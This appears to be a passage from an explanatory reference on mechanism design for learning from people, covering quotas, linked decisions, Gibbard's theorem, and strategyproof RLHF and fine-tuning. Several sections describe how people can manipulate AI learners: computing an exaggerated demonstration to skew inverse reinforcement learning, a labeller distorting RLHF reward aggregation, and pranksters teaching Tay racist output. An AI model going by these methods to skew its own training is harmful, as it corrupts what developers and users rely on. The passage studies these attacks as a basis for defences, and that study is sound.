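A robot can have an advantage over a human decision maker here. If its owner really can't or won't override the rule, the worker has nobody to plead with, so the robot doesn't need to make this concession.

### Quotas when lies never come to light

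A robot that carries a box may never find out whether the order was late, but its owner can still limit how often the worker asks. Suppose the worker has one request left. Using it on a job that can wait is worth 1 to her, and saving it for an urgent job k rounds away is worth 3δᵏ. If δ is 0.9, saving it is better when the urgent job is up to ten rounds away. She doesn't know when the next urgent job will come, but if the request never expires, waiting for one is better as long as δ is at least 0.5.

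To keep the arrangement going, the owner can renew the quota in blocks. Since half of the jobs are urgent, he allows requests in half of the rounds, and unused requests expire at the end of the block. An honest worker then asks only for urgent jobs until her requests run out, or until she has as many requests as rounds left and might as well use them all. Some decisions are wrong even then, because a block may contain more or fewer urgent jobs than requests. The table gives this reference's own calculations:

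| Rounds in a block | Requests | She is honest throughout if δ is at least | Wrong decisions if she is honest | Net gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.78 | 19% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.97 | 12% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 50 | practically 1 | 4% | 0.36 |

A longer block evens out the luck, but she may then have to wait a long time to use a request she saves. If she is very patient, the lies that remain in long blocks do little harm. She mostly lies when she has nearly as many requests as rounds left, and she uses a request on a job that can wait instead of on a similar job a little later. At a δ of 0.9, though, a block of 100 rounds would fail badly. She wouldn't need her fiftieth request for dozens of rounds, so she would start by asking for help with everything.

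A quota also works only if she values help most where the owner most wants to give it. If she would rather have help with dull jobs than urgent ones, she will save her requests for the dull ones.

### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) turned the quota into a general method in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. Townsend (1982) had studied an earlier version in insurance, where limiting how often a person can claim to have a low income makes the outcome nearly efficient.

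One of their examples is a vote. Two people choose between a and b, and each prefers one option either weakly, with a value of 1, or strongly, with a value of 2. Ideally, when they disagree, the one who feels more strongly gets her way. But if they decide only once, both will claim to feel strongly. The best fair rule is then to count votes and toss a coin when they disagree.

Now suppose they face many such decisions. Each person must announce a strong preference for option a on a quarter of them, a weak preference for a on another quarter, a strong preference for option b on a third quarter, and a weak preference for b on the rest. The rule treats these announcements as true. If a person feels strongly about one decision and weakly about another, swapping the two announcements would make her more likely to win where she cares less. She has no reason to do that, so she is as honest as the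 quotas allow.

This works under several conditions:

- Each person's payoff depends only on her own preferences and the decisions, and the payoffs from different decisions simply add up.
- Preferences are independent across people and across decisions.
- The designer knows how often each preference occurs.
- The rule that the designer wants to carry out is efficient, which means that no other rule would make one person better off on average without making someone else worse off. Otherwise people might gain by swapping their announcements.

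Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked decisions, K, grows, every equilibrium gives each person close to the payoff she would get if everyone were honest. She can also secure that payoff by being as honest as the budget allows, whatever the others do. No payments are necessary, and groups gain almost nothing by colluding. To stay within the budget, people must lie on a share of decisions that shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of decisions roughly halves the share. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty. The theorem still holds, and the share of lies goes to zero as K grows.

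If the decisions come one after another, the result also depends on δ. For any shortfall the designer will accept, it holds if K is large enough and δ is close enough to 1 for that K. K must be chosen first, because a δ that is high enough for a short series may be too low for a longer one.

In practice, the designer may not know the frequencies. Suppose 70 percent of the worker's jobs are urgent, but the owner allows requests for only half. In a long block, the robot will then wrongly refuse about a fifth of all jobs. The owner could set the quota from the worker's record, but the worker's share of urgent jobs is lasting, and she gains by exaggerating it. She therefore has the same incentive to mislead as she does about her pace, even though she has new information each day.

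### When the information lasts for several rounds

Most private information lasts for a while and then changes, unlike a preference that never changes or a job that is new each time. A sore back lasts for weeks, and a busy season for months. Economists often model this with a Markov chain, in which the chance of each new state depends only on the current one. The main results require the chain to be irreducible, meaning every state can eventually be reached from every other, so today's information doesn't help predict the distant future.

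*Dynamic sender–receiver games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2013) studies a sender who knows the state and a receiver who acts on her reports. He sees neither the state nor his own payoffs, so he never finds out whether she lied. He also hasn't committed to a rule for acting on her reports. If he misuses her honest reports, she can stop giving him information.

In their opening example, the two possible states are independent from round to round, and the sender always prefers the same action. A quota over two rounds keeps her honest if

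δ > (4−2c)/(3−c),

where c, between 1 and 2, is her payoff when the receiver takes the other action in the state where she minds it less. In that state, her preferred action would give her 2. If c is 5/3, a false claim is worth a third as much to her as a true one, as with the urgent jobs, and the threshold is again 0.5.

Their first theorem covers longer quotas and states that persist. As δ approaches 1, the players can get close to any outcome that meets two conditions:

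1. The receiver does at least as well as he would by ignoring the reports.
2. The sender can't gain by a pattern of lies that keeps the frequency of each report right.

To test the second condition, we only need to check whether she would gain by permuting her reports, for example by saying "urgent" when a job can wait and vice versa. In the urgent-jobs example, honesty gives her 3 + 0 across the two cases and the swap gives her 0 + 1, so the condition holds. How common each state is doesn't matter. The theorem also requires that some outcome strictly satisfy both conditions, and that both players see the same random draw each round.

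A second theorem shows the limits of such arrangements when there are only two states, when the states are independent, or when a state lasts until a random shock replaces it. In these cases, every equilibrium satisfies the two conditions at any δ below 1, so the receiver gains nothing in the long run from a more sophisticated test than counting reports. He may gain from one when the states follow other patterns. Renault and colleagues give an example with five states in a ring, where the state moves one step in either direction each round. The sender would gain by swapping two neighbouring states in her reports, and the receiver couldn't detect this by counting alone. But the swap would soon force her either to report an impossible jump or to accept a bad outcome, so checking each report against the previous one can keep her honest if she is patient and the gain from swapping isn't too large.

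How long a state lasts therefore affects how patient players have to be in these cases, but not what very patient players can achieve. If a job has a 90 percent chance of being as urgent as the one before, a block has to be about nine times as long to keep the share of wrong decisions the same (this reference's calculation). For a share of 4 percent, that means about 900 rounds instead of 100. Shortening the rounds doesn't solve this, because it raises δ but also makes each state last for more rounds.

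In these games, the sender's payoff may depend on the state. In *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, Margaria and Smolin (2017) study senders whose payoff doesn't depend on it, such as a salesperson who wants to make a sale regardless of the product's quality. They prove that a form of the folk theorem holds if the senders are patient and their information follows a similar Markov chain.

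Persistence causes a further problem when several people have private information, because one person can predict another's reports. Escobar and Toikka (2013) show this in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* with two firms that want the lower-cost firm to make each sale at a high price. Firm 1's cost is either low or high, and firm 2's is either medium or very high, with medium below high. Each firm's cost stays the same from one round to the next with probability p. If both are honest, firm 2 makes a quarter of the sales.

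A plain quota requires each firm to report each of its two costs half the time. Firm 2 can meet this requirement and still cheat by reporting a medium cost exactly when firm 1 reported a high cost in the previous round. Firm 1's cost is probably still high, so firm 2 makes the sale in about p/2 of all rounds, or 45 percent when p is 0.9. Firm 2 gives up the chance of a better sale in some of these rounds, but cheating is still profitable if p is high enough.

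Escobar and Toikka replace the quota with a test of credibility. The test groups rounds by the combination of reports in the previous round and the other firm's report in the current one. Within each group, a firm must make each report about as often as an honest firm would. If a firm fails, random reports with the right statistical pattern replace its own for the rest of the block, after which it gets a fresh start. An honest player is very likely to pass, whatever the others do.

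With this test, patient players can get close to any efficient outcome that gives each player more than the payoff the others could hold her to by repeating a fixed set of actions. The theorem holds as δ approaches 1. It requires that each player know her own payoffs, that the players' information change independently and never become permanently stuck, and that the players be able to punish anyone who departs from the agreed actions. If the information never changes, even extremely patient players may be unable to reach an efficient outcome in some games.

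### Telling the two cases apart

More patience makes lying more attractive to a person when her information stays the same and the learner's use of it hurts her, but it makes honesty more attractive when the information is new each time and she values the relationship. To judge whether patience helps, a designer therefore needs to know how long the learner can use a piece of information against the person and what she would lose if the learner stopped trusting her.

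Between these extremes, the effect of patience can change direction. Suppose a worker whose back is fine can tell a robot that it hurts, so that the robot takes the heavy items. The false report costs her 2 at once, because she has to see the company doctor. With a probability of one in five, the doctor finds her out, and she loses the robot's help with urgent jobs, worth 1.5 a round, for good. Otherwise the lighter work is worth 3 in each later round until her condition changes and the robot asks again. If π is the chance of that happening in any round, honesty pays when

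2 + 0.3δ/(1−δ) ≥ 2.4x/(1−x), where x = δ(1−π).

The table gives the results of this calculation, which is this reference's own:

| Her condition lasts on average | Honesty pays if δ is |
|---|---|
| For good | at most 0.49 |
| 20 rounds | at most 0.52 or at least 0.992 |
| 5 rounds | at most 0.64 or at least 0.95 |
| 2 rounds | any value |

An impatient worker is honest because lying makes her worse off now, while a moderately patient one lies to get the lighter work. As δ rises further, the gain from lying levels off because her condition will eventually change, but the value of the relationship keeps growing. If her condition never changes, the gain from lying also keeps growing and stays larger than the value of the relationship.

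The published theorems are less specific about this middle range. They mostly cover what happens as δ approaches 1 while the rate of change stays fixed, and they don't specify how patient people must be for a given rate. A fixed secret also doesn't always stay hidden. Renault and colleagues mention work by Golosov and others on an adviser who reports repeatedly on a state that never changes. In some versions of that model, there are complicated equilibria in which she fully reveals the state after a finite number of rounds.

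A designer can also make lasting information work more like fresh information by letting the robot's estimate expire. If the robot discards the report at random, once every five rounds on average, and sends the worker back to the doctor, she loses another 2 and runs the same risk each time she lies again. The row for five rounds then applies even if her condition never changes.

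## Learning from several people who disagree

Suppose two warehouse workers share a packing bench, and a robot sets its height on a scale from 0 to 10. One works best at 4 and the other at 8. In the learning phase, each worker shows the robot a height, and in the deployment phase, the robot keeps the bench at the average of the two. If both workers show the height they really want, the bench ends up at 6. This is a reasonable compromise because 6 minimizes the sum of squared distances from 4 and 8.

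But the taller worker can do better by exaggerating. If she shows 10 while her colleague shows 4, the average rises to 7. Her colleague then does best to show 0, which brings it down to 5. Both are now at opposite ends of the scale, and neither can do better by changing only her own demonstration. The taller worker is 3 away from her preferred height, instead of 2 when both were truthful, but if she went back to showing 8, the bench would drop to 4.

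The robot has tried to serve both workers throughout, so it pursues a compromise that neither would have chosen, and each has a reason to mislead it in favor of her own goal. If it served only one worker, it would share her goal, and she would have no motive to mislead it.

### Why almost every rule invites strategy

Fickinger and colleagues call this kind of situation a multi-principal assistance game. One robot acts for several people, its principals, whose preferences may differ widely. In the version they study, each person gives a demonstration, and the robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. A designer could choose another aim, such as making the worst-off person as well off as possible, but would face the same difficulty.

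They show this with a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1978. They treat each demonstration as a vote and the robot's learning rule as the method of counting. A rule is straightforward if every person has a dominant strategy. If people care only about what the robot does afterwards, and their preferences can take any form, the theorem leaves only two kinds of straightforward rule, along with random mixtures of them:

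- rules that only ever choose between two outcomes;
- rules under which one person decides alone.

For instance, the robot could pick one of the two workers at random and copy her. Each worker would then show the bench height she really wants, but the bench would end up at 4 or 8, never at 6.

The theorem doesn't apply if the designer knows that each worker's preferences have a single peak, meaning that she has one best height and likes the bench less the further it is from there. If a third worker wants 7, the robot could use the median of the three heights, which is 7. The worker who wants 4 gains nothing by showing 0, because the median stays at 7. She could move it only by showing more than 7, which would raise it further from the height she wants. Fickinger and colleagues object that rewards in real tasks often have several peaks. For example, a worker may like the bench low for heavy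 boxes and high for writing labels, and dislike anything in between.

### Calculating the best exaggeration

Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly work out how to mislead a robot that learns by one widely used family of methods, though this might seem too hard for most people to work out themselves. These methods assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground. The robot pools all the demonstrations and picks the weights that make them most likely. With those weights, the behaviour it expects has the same feature counts as the average demonstration.

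A person who knows this can aim for an average that suits her. If there are N people, and f is the feature count of the behaviour she wants from the robot, her own demonstration should come as close as possible to

N × f − (the sum of the others' feature counts).

For the taller worker this is 2×8 − 4 = 12, and the closest available height is 10. In a larger task, finding the closest demonstration is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the task. She needs to know what the others have shown. An earlier workshop version, also from 2020, calls the result an approximate best response because it targets feature counts rather than her reward directly.

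The workshop version tests the method on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and demonstrations of 40 steps. The strategic person gives the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. The honest path is her best choice when the other person cares only about the first feature, which they both value. If the other person instead cares only about the third, which is worth nothing to her, she does better with a different path that distorts the robot's estimate.

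Exaggeration has also spoiled a real system. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Sending it messages took almost no effort, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters sent extreme messages and sent them in extreme numbers.

### Demonstrations with consequences

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to collect demonstrations that matter to the person who gives them. She then maximises

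β × (her reward from her own demonstration) + (her reward from what the robot does).

At β = 0, only the robot's later behaviour matters to her, and Gibbard's theorem applies in full. They call a mechanism "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions.

In the grid, the strategic person became honest once β exceeded about 100, and total welfare rose significantly. The calculation replaces her reward from the robot's behaviour with a squared difference in feature counts, so this threshold depends on the units and doesn't carry over to other tasks.

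The bench shows what β does in a simpler case. Suppose each worker has to work at the height she shows, and her discomfort is the square of the distance from her preferred height, both then and later. This reference's own calculation gives an equilibrium in which each exaggerates by 1/β, as long as the scale allows it:

| β | The taller worker shows | The shorter worker shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
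| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 8.01 | 3.99 |

As with Laffont and Tirole's firm, a small enough lie costs almost nothing, so no finite β removes the exaggeration completely.

Fickinger and colleagues obtain full honesty by assuming that rewards take discrete values. If the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, they state that every mechanism is straightforward when β > M. For other discrete rewards, the condition is β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest difference between a person's best reward and any lower one. As in the one-person calculation, the condition compares what a person loses by lying, which is at least βγ, with what they gain, which is at most M.

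Suppose three ways of packing a box are worth 10, 9 and 4 to a worker. Then M is 10 and γ is 1, so β has to be above 10. This is hard to achieve if the robot will be in use for a long time. If the worker repeats her demonstration for n shifts and the robot then acts indefinitely, β equals (1−δⁿ)/δⁿ. Getting it above 10 takes 23 learning shifts at a δ of 0.9 and 239 at a δ of 0.99 (this reference's calculation). Even this many shifts is enough only if she would have to lie in every one of them.

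### Testing the bounds

The two bounds are correct when a demonstration is a single choice but fail for longer tasks, because the paper defines M as the largest reward for one step, and the robot's later behaviour may consist of many steps.

A counterexample shows the problem. A task has ten steps, each worth 0 or 1, so M is 1 and a β of 2 should be enough. Trajectory A is worth 10 to a worker and trajectory B is worth 9. The other person's demonstration determines which of them the robot "wants" from her, in the sense that it later gives her a trajectory worth 10 if she showed that one and 0 otherwise:

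| | The robot's rule favours A | The robot's rule favours B |
|---|---|---|
| She shows A | 2×10 + 10 = 30 | 2×10 + 0 = 20 |
| She shows B | 2×9 + 0 = 18 | 2×9 + 10 = 28 |

One person's best demonstration depends on what the other person shows, so the mechanism isn't straightforward. The bound holds again if M is the largest reward for a whole trajectory, which requires β above 10.

The gap γ needs the same correction. Suppose single steps can be worth 1, 0.6, 0.5 or 0, so γ is 0.4. One route has steps worth 0.6 and 0.5, and the only other route has steps worth 1 and 0. Their totals, 1.1 and 1, differ by only 0.1. The published formula gives a threshold of 1/0.4 = 2.5, but the safe threshold is 1.1/0.1 = 11.

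No β can solve the problem of ties. If two demonstrations are equally good for her, she loses nothing by choosing either, so she will choose whichever moves the robot in her favour. That may depend on what the others show, so she has no dominant strategy. The harm is limited, since she still picks one of her best options and her demonstration is still literal. But a robot that draws strong conclusions from her choice between two equally good aisles may be relying on a strategic choice.

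The bounds also assume that the reward a person gets from her demonstration is the reward the robot is trying to learn. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages can harm the sender. People would probably have behaved better there, but the chatbot would have learned what they are willing to let an employer see.

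### How many demonstrations are enough

In the workshop version, Fickinger and colleagues ask how long people must demonstrate before dishonesty no longer benefits them. Several people take turns operating a robot, picking one of several options each turn. Each person has T turns, and her truthfulness is the share of them in which she picks one of her favourite options. After all the turns, the robot makes one choice for everybody.

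Let R* be the value of a favourite option to her and Δ the gap to her next best option. The theorem follows from a short argument:

1. If she is truthful less than a fraction f of the time, she picks a worse option in more than (1−f)T turns.
2. Each of these costs her at least Δ, so she loses more than (1−f)TΔ.
3. The most she can gain from the robot's single choice is R*, if it changes from something worthless to her favourite.
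4. She is therefore always better off being truthful throughout if (1−f)TΔ is larger than R*, that is, if

T > R* / ((1−f)Δ).

With R* = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the number of turns has to be above these values:

| Strategies ruled out | Turns per person |
|---|---|
| Truthful less than 50% of the time | 20 |
| Truthful less than 90% of the time | 100 |
| Truthful less than 99% of the time | 1,000 |

The theorem guarantees only that she will be mostly truthful. With these numbers, up to 10 lies can still benefit her, however many turns she has. The number of turns needed also grows in proportion to how much the robot is used later. If it makes 50 choices instead of one, and she weights them all equally, she needs more than 5,000 turns to rule out strategies that are truthful less than 90 percent of the time. The argument also assumes that the other people don't change their behaviour in response to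 hers. If they punish her for honest choices by picking options she dislikes on their own turns, she may lose more than R* by being honest.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot count each person's most frequent choice as her vote and pick the option with the most votes. A few lies then have no effect, because a person has to lie often enough to change her own most frequent choice. If every favourite is worth less than C and beats the next best option by more than ε, honest voting is a dominant strategy when T > 2C/ε. With C at 1 and ε at 0.1, the threshold is again 20 turns.

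Ties weaken this result too. Suppose two options are worth 1 to her, a third is worth 0.9 and a fourth is worth nothing. With 21 turns, she can pick her two favourites 7 and 6 times and the third option 8 times, which makes the third option her vote. She loses 0.8 by doing this, but gains 0.9 if her vote means that option is chosen instead of the worthless one. With more than 30 turns, she would lose more than she could gain (this reference's calculation).

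### Announcing a vote and demonstrating it

Demonstrating makes lying less attractive, even when the demonstration matters no more than the robot's choice. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who vote on three options, with ties broken at random. Each person's values for the options add up to 1.

Take a voter who values the options at 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The only case in which she can gain by lying is when the other two votes are split between her lesser options. If she votes for her favourite, all three options tie, and she can expect (0.55 + 0.40 + 0.05)/3 = 0.33. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.40. When she demonstrates with β = 1, she also gets the value of the option she picks:

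| | Picks her favourite | Picks her second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Demonstrating | 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88 | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 |

So she lies when she only has to announce her vote, but not when she has to bear its consequences for a round. The share of possible sets of values that allows manipulation falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3(1+2β)) for any β, which is 1/63 at β = 10 and never reaches zero (this reference's calculation).

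The workshop version gives 1/9 as the share of cases open to manipulation by announcing but not by demonstrating. That share should be 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9.

### Getting a full ranking

Honest demonstrations may still not tell the robot enough. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither of them would ever demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a mechanism that gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking:

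1. In each round, every person picks an option. The robot carries it out only if she hasn't picked it before.
2. An option picked in round t gets 1/t points.
3. After each round, the robot may stop and choose an option completely at random. With M options, the probability of this is 1 − 1/2^(1/M).
4. If all M rounds pass, it draws an option with a probability proportional to its points.

A person can enjoy each option only once, so if she is impatient (δ below 1), she picks the best one first, then the second best, and so on. Here her impatience helps the designer. The draw at the end also favours an honest order. Each person hands out the same number of points, so moving an option up her list raises its chances by the same amount whatever the others do.

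She may still try to avoid giving points to her worst option by repeating an earlier choice in the last round. In the example, this raises the expected value of the final draw from 0.33 to 0.36 for the person who ranks the options in the order listed. The robot can prevent this by filling in the last place itself (this reference's calculation).

The stopping probability adds up to one half over all the rounds. The workshop version leaves out the "1 −" in the formula. With ten options, a robot using the workshop formula would stop after the first round 93 percent of the time.

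Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible total reward to the average total that the mechanism achieves. Fickinger and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than √(M log M), where M is the number of options, however many people there are. Going from 10 to 100 options multiplies this bound by about 4.5, while the worst case for a random choice becomes 10 times as bad. But the guarantee is loose. In the example with three options, the robot picks the good compromise only 30 percent of the time and achieves an average total of 0.66 instead of 0.8.

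### When feedback costs nothing

Language model developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid labellers compare pairs of answers, the developer estimates a reward function from their choices, and the model learns to produce answers with a high estimated reward. A labeller doesn't have to live with the answer she picks, so β is close to zero and the problem returns in full.

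Suppose one labeller cares only about the accuracy of answers and another only about their warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The labellers' rewards add up to 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a system that maximises the total should choose A. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, the two reports on warmth cancel out. The system then chooses B, and her own reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

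A method is strategyproof if honest feedback is a dominant strategy for each labeller. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods, including ones designed for labellers with different values, allow this kind of manipulation. It also proves that a single strategic labeller can do almost unlimited harm. Suppose nine labellers value only answer A, at 1 each, and a tenth values only answer B, at 0.01. If reports can go up to 10, the tenth labeller can report 10 for B, which beats the combined 9 for A. The total value to the labellers then falls from 9 to 0.01.

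Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method must in the worst case do k times worse than the best policy. The difficulty arises when each labeller has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, and all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. With ten labellers, the shared second choice has a total value of 9.9 and each favourite only about 1. By Gibbard's theorem, a rule that nobody can manipulate must in effect either let one person decide or limit the choice to two answers, so it can't reliably find the shared second choice.

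Their own algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gives up a little of both goals. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most likely. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. Because of the margins, this gives a range of possible medians.
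3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

The median works here for the same reason as with the bench. A labeller who likes warmth has nothing to gain if the median weight on warmth is already positive, and if it is negative, she can't change it by exaggerating her preference. This only works if the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which rules out the difficult case with the shared second choice.

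Because the estimates contain errors, a labeller may still gain slightly by lying, but this possible gain shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes. The policy approaches the best one as both n and the number of labellers, k, increase. Estimation errors add a term to the upper bound on the policy's loss that grows as k/√n, so with ten times as many labellers, each must make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that term constant.

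The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If six labellers give jokes a weight of 1 and four give them −10, the median is 1 and the system adds jokes, although the weights sum to −34. The algorithm suits groups whose median weight is close to their average weight, and a designer should check this before using it where a minority has much more at stake.

### Charging people for their influence

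Using money is another way around Gibbard's theorem. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a company that adapts one language model for several groups, such as the hospitals in a city. Each group reports how many members it has and how much it values each possible answer. The company maximises the total value, minus a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point.

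Without payments, honest reporting is rarely a group's best strategy. If a group values some answers more than others, and places some value even on its least favourite, it can always gain by reporting a lower value for that least favourite. The model then produces that answer less often and the ones the group prefers more often. As with the bench, groups report more polarised preferences than they have.

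Sun and colleagues solve this by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard tool from auction theory. Each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others. In the example with accuracy and warmth, the labeller who cares about accuracy pays nothing if she is honest, because the other labeller would get answer A in any case, and she ends up with 0.5. If she lies, the system switches to B and the other labeller loses 0.5. She has to pay that amount, which leaves her with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

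With the charges, reporting both its size and its preferences truthfully is a dominant strategy for a group, and honesty remains approximately best when the reports contain errors. Experiments with real language models confirmed that without the charges a group can gain by lying, and that the charges remove this incentive.

The method fits customers who share the cost of a service, but it would be strange to charge warehouse workers for influence over a robot at their own bench. Willingness to pay also poorly measures how much something matters to people when some are much richer than others. Fickinger and colleagues raise this objection against voting schemes in which people pay for influence.

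### Paying labellers for good answers

When labellers are hired, the developer pays them, and may worry more about carelessness than about hidden aims. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose a bonus for labellers who do well on "golden questions", to which the developer already knows the answers. The answers should be highly certain, and the questions should look like the normal ones so that labellers can't take care only over those they recognise as tests. In experiments, golden questions revealed labellers' behaviour better than the usual survey check of telling people to tick a particular box.

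But honest people agree on questions that have a certain answer, so these questions can show that a labeller is paying attention, not that she is honest about warmth and accuracy.

When no correct answer is known, the developer can compare labellers' answers with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older methods, such as Bayesian truth serum and output agreement, that use payments to elicit honest opinions. A simple bonus for agreeing with another labeller can encourage dishonesty when people really differ. If 70 percent prefer one answer, someone in the minority earns the bonus 70 percent of the time by siding with the majority, but only 30 percent of the time by being honest. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a more elaborate agreement-based scheme meant to reward both effort and truthfulness.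 They hope to prove that it works but have not yet done so.

### Weighting people by past accuracy

A developer can also reward people with influence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) study a navigation service that asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested and later checks their answers against sensors in the road. The service averages the drivers' reports, giving some drivers more weight than others. Each driver wants to keep her weight high for the influence or the pay it brings.

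A poorly designed weighting rule encourages people to exaggerate. Suppose a driver reports the probability that a road is congested, and the outcome is recorded as 1 for congested or 0 for clear. She gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is only within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If she believes the probability is 0.6 and reports that, her expected weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If she reports 0.8 or more, her expected weight rises to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

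Hao and Duan's rule instead multiplies her weight after each round by

1 − α × (report − outcome)²,

where α is a small step size. If she believes the probability is q and reports r, the expected squared error is (r−q)² + q(1−q), which is lowest when r = q. With a belief of 0.6, it is 0.24 if she is honest and 0.28 if she reports 0.8.

The service's goal is to do nearly as well as if it had relied from the start on the driver who turns out to be the most accurate. With N drivers and T rounds, its total squared error exceeds that driver's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2), so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90 percent of the weight after 500 rounds. If the check is wrong with probability at most ε, a driver's best lie moves her report by at most ε.

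Other common methods each have a weakness. Methods that estimate the truth from the reports themselves reward people for following the majority. Taking the median gives people no reason to lie, but it never gives more weight to the most accurate of them. Hedge, a popular rule that shrinks people's weights exponentially with their error, can reward lying, though the best lie is small if the steps are small. With five workers, 500 rounds and the step size that Hao and Duan recommend, someone who believes 0.6 would report about 0.603. With a step size of 1, she would report about 0.68 (this reference's calculation).

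Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge from radio measurements whether a channel was in use. Their rule gave better results than every alternative they tried. They had proposed an earlier form of the rule in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024).

The proof of honesty considers only a person's own weight, but her influence depends on her share of the total weight, and so also on how well the others do. More importantly, the proof assumes that she doesn't care what the system decides. A driver who wants a road to herself may accept losing some weight if a false report of congestion keeps others away. And no sensor can show who was right about the height of a bench.

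An early proposal, *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators* (da Silva, 2009), uses reputation in such a case. Its example is a couple who teach a robot to drive their children to school, one driving aggressively and the other very cautiously. After both have demonstrated, the robot drives and they criticise what it does. A person's credibility rises if the robot's driving improves after her criticism, and falls if it gets worse. Because the two disagree about what counts as better, the driving counts as improved only if at least one measure, such as the number of crashes or the length of the trip, gets better and none gets worse.

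da Silva expects this to keep the criticism honest but doesn't prove it, and the definition leaves out the cases that matter most. If a criticism makes the trip safer but slower, it counts as neither an improvement nor a decline. The cautious parent can therefore push for caution every time, even where she privately thinks the robot should speed up, and her credibility stays the same.

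## Asking questions instead of watching

A learner that asks questions can choose them, instead of waiting for the person to do something informative. It needs far fewer questions if it uses each answer to choose the next one, which is called adaptive preference elicitation. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* describes a method that assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities after every answer, and picks the most informative next question. In simulations, the method's estimates were about twice as accurate as those of established methods. In a representative survey of 2,000 people in the United States, the method was also faster.

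But an answer to an adaptive question also steers what comes next, and that can be a reason to lie.

### Lying to get a better offer

In an example made up for this reference, an experimenter wants to know what a lottery ticket is worth to a person. She would be equally happy with the ticket or $4 in cash, but he knows only that the value lies between $0 and $10. He offers her $5 or the ticket. If she takes the money, he infers that the ticket is worth less than $5 to her and next offers $2.50 or the ticket. If she takes the ticket, he next offers $7.50 or the ticket. He gives her what she chooses both times.

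| | First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $5 | The ticket, worth 4, over $2.50 | 5 + 4δ |
| Pretends to prefer the ticket | The ticket, worth 4 | $7.50 | 4 + 7.5δ |

The person gains by lying if 4 + 7.5δ > 5 + 4δ, or δ > 2/7 (about 0.29). Interview questions are seconds apart, so δ is almost 1 and the designer can't rely on impatience to keep the person truthful. A pricing program can make the learner wait before it uses an answer, but that would defeat the purpose of a quick interview.

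The experimenter can remove her motive to lie by fixing the questions in advance. If he offers $2.50, $5 and $7.50 whatever she answers, each answer affects only that offer, so she does best to be honest every time. This takes three questions instead of two, and the difference grows quickly as he seeks more precision. A fixed list needs 2ᵏ − 1 questions to divide the range into 2ᵏ parts, which takes only k adaptive questions. To find her value to within 10 cents, he needs 7 adaptive questions or 99 fixed ones.

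### Paying for one answer drawn at random

Paying out 99 choices would be expensive, and it can create a new reason to lie. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides (Healy, 2026), gives the example of a player who earns $1 if her move matches her opponent's and another $1 if she correctly guesses that move. If she plays the move she expects and also guesses it, she gets $2 or nothing. If she guesses the other move instead, she gets $1 for certain, which a cautious person may prefer.

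Experimenters therefore often pay for only one choice, drawn at random. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) proved that this is essentially the only incentive compatible way to pay if experimenters assume nothing about people except monotonicity. Monotonicity means that a person prefers one set of answers to another if it gives her something at least as good whichever question is drawn, and something better for at least one question.

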